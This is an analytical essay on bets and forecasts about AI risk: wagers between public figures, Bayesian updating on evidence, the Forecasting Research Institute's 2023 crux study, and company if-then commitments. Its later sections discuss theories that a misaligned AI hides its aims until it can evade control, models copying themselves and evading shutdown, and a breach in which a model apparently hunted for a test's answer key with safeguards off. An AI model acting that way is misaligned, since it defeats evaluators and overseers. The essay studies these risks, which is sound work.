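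They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game. Two require professional skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The remaining four are at the limit of human ability: writing books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that deserve an Oscar, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

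At these odds, Brundage needs more than a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) for the bet to favor him. Marcus needs only a chance above 9%, so his acceptance shows almost nothing about his forecast, and the two added a note asking readers not to infer it from the odds. Even Brundage's acceptance may not mean he puts his chances above 91%, because both men have promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins. The loser gives up the choice of charity and some reputation, but no extra money.

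The terms are unusually generous about effort and cost. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. The tasks shouldn't need ten entirely separate systems, although some tailoring is acceptable. A panel of judges will decide, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. Marcus and Brundage named no judges when they announced the bet, saying only that they would choose them by agreement. The choice will probably matter, because no published score can show whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre.

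Brundage can miss only two tasks, so even if AI does everything else on the list, it must also succeed at at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. Taylor judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading task, and agreed with Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four. In late 2026 the bet is still open, with about a year to run. The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 2026 is a candidate for the Nobel task, but the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a "scientific" discovery and whether human involvement was small enough.

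In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against human-level AI by 2029. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in the letter *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, after the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk took up neither offer. This is weak evidence that he doubted his prediction, since he may not have wanted the argument or the publicity. The letter also had no tests for when an AI was "smarter than any one human". Taylor later graded Musk's prediction "mostly false", but added that the uneven abilities of AI made it difficult to evaluate.

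### Betting on the end of the world

A person who bets on human extinction cannot collect if she is right. The bet can still work if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and repays a larger sum if humanity still exists on the agreed date.

Caplan (2017), an economist at George Mason University, bet Yudkowsky that misaligned AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date, even if some other catastrophe has occurred. People who appear to be alive count as alive, regardless of any arguments about simulations or deception by AI. Caplan's heirs inherit his right to the money, and Yudkowsky's heirs inherit the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

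Suppose the optimist pays *X* today and the pessimist will repay *Y* after *T* years if the world survives. A pessimist who puts the probability of catastrophe at *p* expects to repay (1 − *p*)*Y* on average. Money due later is cheaper than money due today, because she can earn interest until then. If the interest rate after inflation is *r*, her expected repayment costs (1 − *p*)*Y* / (1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money. She gains on average if this is less than *X*, which means that

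*p* > 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *Y*

With no interest, the threshold for Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet is 1 − 100/200, or 50%. At 3% real interest over 13 years, $100 grows to about $147, and the threshold falls to about 27%. At 5.5%, it grows to $200, and the threshold is zero. Caplan therefore described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. If both sides use the same interest rate, the optimist gains on average when *p* is below the threshold.

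| Bet | Paid first | Repayment after inflation | Years | Break-even risk at 3% interest | Interest rate if the world survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 27% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 44% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 | About 44% | At least 19% |

In a comment under Caplan's announcement, Yudkowsky warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view of his own, so it does not show that he gave extinction by 2030 at least a 27% chance. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a human champion and a computer and one on the US presidential election. Caplan had won every bet he had made, and Yudkowsky half-seriously wanted that winning streak on the side of human survival. Another commenter thought that Caplan's real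 skill was finding people to make bad bets, and someone who chooses opponents carefully enough can indeed keep a perfect record without being an especially good forecaster.

An older bet is better evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. A commenter reported paying him $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates misaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of both happening was below 1%. The bet concerns only what happens if such an AI is created, not when or whether it will be. It has no deadline, so he can lose it but can never clearly win.

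### Later bets and the risk of default

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who had come to favour animal welfare charities over work on AI risk, made a much larger bet. His post, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, records that he sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of advanced AI. If Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will owe €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028.

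Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year, while Colbourn gave himself roughly a 50% chance of never having to repay. Despite this gap, extinction would leave nobody to compare the estimates, and survival would be only about one bit of evidence in Grilo's favour, because he gave it a probability of nearly 100% and Colbourn gave it about 50%.

Grilo's larger worry was that Colbourn might survive and not pay. The more sincerely someone expects the world to end, the less reason they have to save and the more they may already have spent. Grilo calculated that his investments would otherwise grow by about 20% over the period, at 5% a year after inflation. If paid in full, the bet would double his money, so he would come out ahead if he received more than about 60% of what Colbourn owed. Based on what he knew about Colbourn, he expected to receive 90%.

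Strangers can't rely on that kind of knowledge, and Colbourn found no good way to guarantee payment. He had been advised that a contract secured on his house might not hold up in court. A trusted third party could hold the money, or he could lock up cryptocurrency in an automatic contract, but either way he would have to set aside the full repayment or more. Yudkowsky and others in the discussion pointed out that this defeats the purpose, because a person who locks away €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less money to use before the end than if he had never bet.

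Economists and commenters have also asked why anyone who fears the end of the world would bet rather than borrow. Under Caplan's original post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the wager differed from any other loan. A bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. At 3% interest above inflation, Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 in 2017 and owed $147 in 2030 instead of $200, so the loan would be cheaper however likely he thought extinction was. A pessimist has a financial reason to bet only if banks refuse to lend or charge more than the rate in the last column of the table.

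Colbourn said banks had refused him loans because he had assets but no steady income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the lender might sell it if its price fell. One critic estimated that he could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more than twice as much to him as money in 2028. He had offered to bet up to $250,000 because he thought another small bet would attract little attention.

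Publicity is a legitimate reason to bet, but it makes the bet weaker evidence. One commenter objected to people making financially poor bets for the sake of their cause while presenting them as statements of probability. Colbourn denied that his bet was financially poor, since he also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived. He still hoped to find an opponent who dismissed AI risk altogether, because most people who offered to bet against him took the danger fairly seriously.

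Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Colbourn then accepted the terms Yudkowsky had taken in 2017, with $250 paid in advance. Caplan pointed out that he would now double his money in under four years instead of nearly 13. He added that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had asked for the same bet before Colbourn. He argued that people who truly expected AI to kill them would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and said he had never met one who claimed to be doing so.

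This argument has some force against a person who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years, but much less against someone who considers extinction a serious risk. A 10% chance of extinction over 13 years lowers the expected cost of a loan by only about 0.8 percentage points a year, too little to justify running up debts. Even at 60%, Colbourn's overall estimate in the discussion, a heavy borrower has a 40% chance of surviving with the debt and a damaged reputation. Many worried people also want to prevent the catastrophe, and they need their savings and reputation to do so.

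Others refuse to bet for simpler reasons. Mark Bahner, commenting on Caplan's first bet, said he probably wouldn't bet on extinction even after AI had killed a million people, because it would be "just too depressing". Another commenter thought a $100 stake over 13 years was too small to show that either man was sincere. Larger stakes would be better evidence of sincerity but would make default a bigger problem.

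Bets on economic growth avoid much of this difficulty, because both sides can still collect if growth is extraordinary. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's 20-year wager with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history, so a win would be strong evidence that something unprecedented had happened. Official statistics might miss it, for example if AI systems were building things in outer space that no human bought or used. Caplan has agreed to count such production, even though this could make him lose the bet.

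## Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Someone who loses a bet can still decide that the event meant little. That is harder to do if she has named an observation beforehand and said how much it would change her mind. Before the olympiad bet, Christiano wrote down how much a gold medal for AI would raise his estimate of the chance of an abrupt leap in AI's power.

A full statement of how an observation would change a researcher's mind includes her estimate if it occurs, her estimate if it does not, and the probability that it occurs. The two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to what she believes today, so if the observation would alarm her, its absence must reassure her at least slightly.

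### Why agreed evidence can widen a gap

Two people can agree about what a piece of evidence means and still end up further apart after seeing it. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and B puts it at 1%. Both think a particular observation is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. After making the observation, each multiplies their odds by three. A's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and B's go from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40.

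A's odds were about 25 times B's before the observation, and they still are. More observations of the same strength, if independent, would at first widen the gap in percentage points further. After three of them, A would be at 87% and B at 21%. The gap would start to shrink with the fourth, and after six, A would be at 99% and B at 88%.

Reassuring news narrows the gap between A's and B's percentages. Say the observation has a 60% chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. If it doesn't occur, both people's odds of catastrophe halve, so A falls to 11% and B to 0.5%, leaving them less than 11 points apart. To tell whether A and B are responding to evidence, an observer should therefore look at how much each one's odds changed, because the gap between their percentages can mislead.

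### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

An adversarial collaboration is a study in which people who disagree work together to find or test what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after participants in its 2022 tournament had argued for months without converging. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The worried group were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

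The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Critics of the 2022 tournament complained that its participants barely engaged with one another, so the institute asked for much more engagement this time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, each person summarised the other's view, and then the pair tried to think of cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

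At the end of the study, each group could describe most of the other's best arguments. The worried participants accurately reported the sceptics' argument that extinction would require many unlikely steps. But the sceptics' account of the worried view left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader pointed out this omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

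### How the researchers scored a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these and were asked to spend about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used those figures to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

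An event that would terrify everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen. The researchers therefore scored each question by its *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve her logarithmic score on the main question. If *u* is her current estimate of catastrophe and *c* is the probability she gives to a yes, the value is

*c* · *D*(*u*_yes, *u*) + (1 − *c*) · *D*(*u*_no, *u*)

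where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). *D* is the average number of bits she gains by replacing the old estimate *p* with the new estimate *q*, if *q* is right.

In an example from the report, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that the answer to a particular question will be yes at 35%. A yes would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. By the formula, the answer would give her 0.015 bits of information on average. That is about 2% of the 0.72 bits she would gain on average from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The question is a good crux by the study's standards.

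The table shows some of the highest-scoring questions. Each figure is a group median, and the medians in a row may come from different people, so the rows do not average out exactly.

| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates? | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32% |
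| Do two major powers formally declare war and stay at war for a year? | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Do experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | Worried | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| Does METR, or a similar group, find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Worried | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| The same METR question | Sceptical | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Does the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
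| Do top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100? | Sceptical | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.4% of the maximum for the median worried participant and zero for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that strong evidence had appeared. This is sensible, but it is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

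Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and a US law requiring tests of AI before release, scored zero for the median person in both groups. The worried group gave such a law an 80% chance of passing by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 10%. The outcome will be good evidence about who forecasts AI policy better, with a likelihood ratio of 8 for the worried group if the law passes and 4.5 for the sceptics if it does not. But it isn't a crux, because neither group said it would change their view of the danger.

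### How much the best crux would help

The researchers also calculated how much each question would reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. The METR question, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, was the most useful for 49 pairs, more than any other question.

The median pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, started 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and either answer would have changed that by only a few hundredths of a point. Yael put it at 22.9% and would have moved to 30.5% after a yes or 19.4% after a no. A yes would therefore have widened their gap to about 30 points, much as in the example of A and B, and a no would have narrowed it to about 19. Both thought a no more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or about 5% of their disagreement on the researchers'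 logarithmic measure.

The best crux in the study would change minds mostly by making the worried side less worried if the question resolves no. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if it resolved yes, but gave that only a 1% chance.

The question about alignment researchers would be expected to push people's estimates further apart. In the median pair for that question, Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to 34% if they did not. Claire put the risk at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the most likely result was that Riley would become more worried and the gap between the two would widen.

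Participants on the same side could also disagree about what a result would mean. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Xander would raise his estimate from 35% to 45%, because the danger would be closer than he had thought. Zoe, also in the worried group, would be slightly less worried, because the finding would show that testing worked. James, a sceptic, wrote that the abilities might be barely present and that their discovery would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards, so he did not see it as a path to disaster. Participants were even more divided on whether a year of 15% growth in the world economy by 2070 would be a bad sign. Ten said it would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said neither.

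Events before 2030 may reveal little because much of the disagreement is about what happens later. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried group gave 40%. A sceptic with these views can see several years of rapid AI progress without having to change them much.

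Better questions may exist. To look for them, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions that the researchers scored in the same way. But as Karger and colleagues had noted in 2022, short-term questions help only if the events they cover are early signs of the catastrophe. The two sides' disagreement is often about whether they are.

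### How little views moved

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said their reason was that politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

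This also casts doubt on the participants' forecasts of what would change their minds, which can be wrong like any other forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues note that worried participants often expected particular new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several changed those estimates substantially when policymakers just started paying attention. Perhaps the attention surprised them more than any single law would have.

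The answers could also depend on how long people thought about the question. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both disasters happened. After about an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people may have been imagining AI systems out of control, and others a world finally frightened into acting. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of most questions was also largely due to chance, although a few at the top kept their places when the researchers resampled the participants.

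Small changes of view are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who answered described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. That kind of progress is harder on AI catastrophe because nobody can test it by experiment.

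The worried group put more weight than the sceptics on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the worried side needs such arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The superforecasters' record on AI weakens this reply, because in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

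### Checking the statements against events

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but one has probably been answered already. That question is whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof. Under the question's rules, researchers at Open Philanthropy decide whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

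The sceptics made the better forecast. Their median probability for the proof was 20% and the worried group's was 10%, so the proof is one bit of evidence in the sceptics' favour. This runs against the common assumption that people who worry about AI expect it to be more capable.

The proof should hardly change either group's view of the danger. In 2023 the median worried participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and 24% if it did not. The median sceptic's figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Anyone from the study who now cites the proof as a reason for alarm would have to explain why they didn't expect in 2023 that it would be one. A good explanation could be that the proof came three years before the deadline and the question did not ask about speed.

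The METR question is harder to judge. It requires a finding that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The Hugging Face breach involved related abilities but did not demonstrate all three. The wording is also vague. Evading shutdown could mean that a model's copies restart one another on ordinary rented machines, or that the model can break into secure computing clusters and hide there, which is much harder. Two organisations could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

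Another question could resolve on a technicality. It asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system had shown "power-seeking behaviour", which includes hacking that the AI undertakes on its own. The worried group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. If switching off a model after an incident like the breach counts, the answer may already be yes, and the likelihood ratio would be 6 in the worried group's favour. But a sceptic could reasonably say he had pictured something more dramatic. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this problem. People who expect AI to be dangerous may picture a yes as an AI resisting a government, while people who don't may picture an event that barely meets the criteria.

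The sceptics were clearest about actual harm. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second ten times as large. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 described earlier were far smaller, so by their own account the sceptics have had no reason of this kind to change their minds.

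### Theories that expect good behaviour until late

Some people who worry about AI risk expect a misaligned AI to behave well for as long as humans could still stop it. AI 2027 describes a version of this idea, in which a model may be honest only where researchers can check. Critics object that such a theory makes no early predictions, so it deserves less credit than rival theories that do. Gus, a sceptic in the 2023 study, complained of risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". Defenders answer that the theory implies good behaviour, so observing it cannot count against the theory.

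Comparing likelihoods shows that each side is partly right. Suppose someone considers three theories. In the first, ordinary engineering keeps AI well behaved. In the second, AI is misaligned and hides it. In the third, AI is misaligned and shows it early, because it is clumsy or doesn't care who sees. The numbers below are invented.

| Theory | Belief now | Chance of a clean record | Belief after a clean record | Belief after serious misbehaviour |
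|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering works | 50% | 95% | 66% | 9% |
| Misaligned and hidden | 25% | 90% | 31% | 9% |
| Misaligned and visible | 25% | 10% | 3% | 82% |

A clean record is only weak evidence against the theory of hidden misalignment, as its defenders say. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 90 in favor of its main rival, the theory that engineering works, which is less than a tenth of a bit of evidence. Because the ratio slightly favors the rival, the critics are also right that a clean record doesn't support the theory of hidden misalignment.

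A clean record should still reassure a worried person who takes all three theories seriously. Her total belief in misalignment falls from 50% to 34%, because visible misalignment would probably have been seen. Her remaining worry is almost entirely about hidden misalignment, which is the hardest kind to test for. She has revised her beliefs correctly, but to an observer she may seem to be retreating to a theory that nothing can refute. To tell the difference, the observer would need to know whether she had lowered her total.

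If she would treat serious misbehaviour as strong evidence of misalignment, she also has to treat its absence as at least weak evidence against misalignment. And misbehaviour is far stronger evidence for the theory that misalignment is visible than for the theory that it stays hidden. Someone who has predicted good behaviour until late should be surprised by an incident like the Hugging Face breach, and shouldn't present it as confirming that prediction.

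The invented table's 5% chance of serious misbehaviour if engineering works is too low to represent the calm side fairly. Many people on the calm side expect plenty of incidents, as they do with any complex technology. If they would have given the incidents of 2026 a 60% chance, those incidents are much weaker evidence of misalignment than the last column suggests. Such figures are usable only if both sides state them before the next incident.

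Supporters of the theory of hidden misalignment can also derive earlier predictions from it if they spell out the steps that lead to successful deception. An AI that will successfully deceive its developers may first try and fail for a while. If abilities grow gradually, somebody should catch a model attempting something egregious before any model can get away with it. A supporter who expects no such warning has to believe that the ability to deceive will arrive suddenly, or that models will judge their own limits well enough to wait. Researchers could look for consequences of either belief, for example by testing whether models can tell when someone is watching.

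The 2023 study included two questions of this sort. The worried group gave a 15% chance that by 2030 a leading model would demonstrate that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period, and the sceptics gave 5%. On the METR question, the median was 25% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics. A yes to the METR question would favour the worried group by 25 to 1, or 4.6 bits, and a no would favour the sceptics by 1.3 to 1, or 0.4 bits. So the worried participants made predictions that could count against them before any catastrophe, though they thought a no more likely on both questions. However, both questions are about what AI can do, and a model could be able to deceive without being inclined to.

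Early warnings matter to the sceptics' case too. In the 2023 study, worried participants said one of the best sceptical arguments was that dangers would become apparent in time to deal with them. Some respondents to a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The Hugging Face breach fits the first half of that prediction reasonably well, since people found out about a serious incident before any disaster. But the model was apparently looking for a test's answer key, with its safeguards off, so the breach is little evidence of whether anyone would catch a model with a hidden aim. That warnings will lead to adequate rules is a separate prediction, and sceptics could state in advance how strict the rules would have to be and by when.

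In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, assuming that AI advances rapidly by 2030. If the institute's panel judges in 2030 that progress was rapid, it can ask the same experts again and see whether their estimates are near 10%.

### Company thresholds as commitments

AI companies can make a related kind of pledge, called an "if-then commitment". The company says that if its systems reach a certain level of ability, it will take a specified step, such as improving security or pausing training until safeguards are ready. Open Philanthropy links the growing interest in such commitments to disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and notes that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

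People with opposite forecasts can sign the same if-then commitment, because they only have to agree on what to do if the trigger occurs, not on how likely it is. If a company agreed to pause when METR found the three dangerous abilities, a sceptical executive might expect a 1% chance of having to pause by 2030 and a worried one 25%. This makes agreement easier, but it also means that a signature is little evidence of what a company believes, since someone who is sure the condition will never arise gives up almost nothing by signing.

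The trigger needs careful wording for the same reasons a forecast does. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy defined the first signs of self-replication as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks. Under such a definition, a model that could replicate itself would count as safe if the testers failed to bring out the ability. A trigger that refers to the ability itself avoids this problem, but then someone, usually the company, has to judge whether the model has it.

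In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, which applies if the company either observes or expects AI to speed up AI progress by a sufficient amount. In an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

Acting on an expectation makes sense as a precaution, because if AI research begins to accelerate sharply, a company that waits for clear measurements may have little time left to respond. The measurements are also poor. METR's range for Anthropic that month was 1.3 to 3 times the old rate of progress, so if a threshold were set at double the old rate, the company could argue either that it had been crossed or that it had not.

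As a public record, though, an expectation is much weaker than an observation, because outsiders cannot check what a company expects. They could not have caught Anthropic if it had privately expected the speed-up and kept quiet. The announcement is also not clearly an admission against Anthropic's interests, because investors reading a securities filing may welcome faster progress. Anthropic could make the claim checkable by publishing the forecast behind it. For example, it might give a 70% chance that METR will estimate Anthropic's progress at more than 2.5 times the historical rate by the end of 2027, and say whether it would withdraw its declaration if the estimate were lower.
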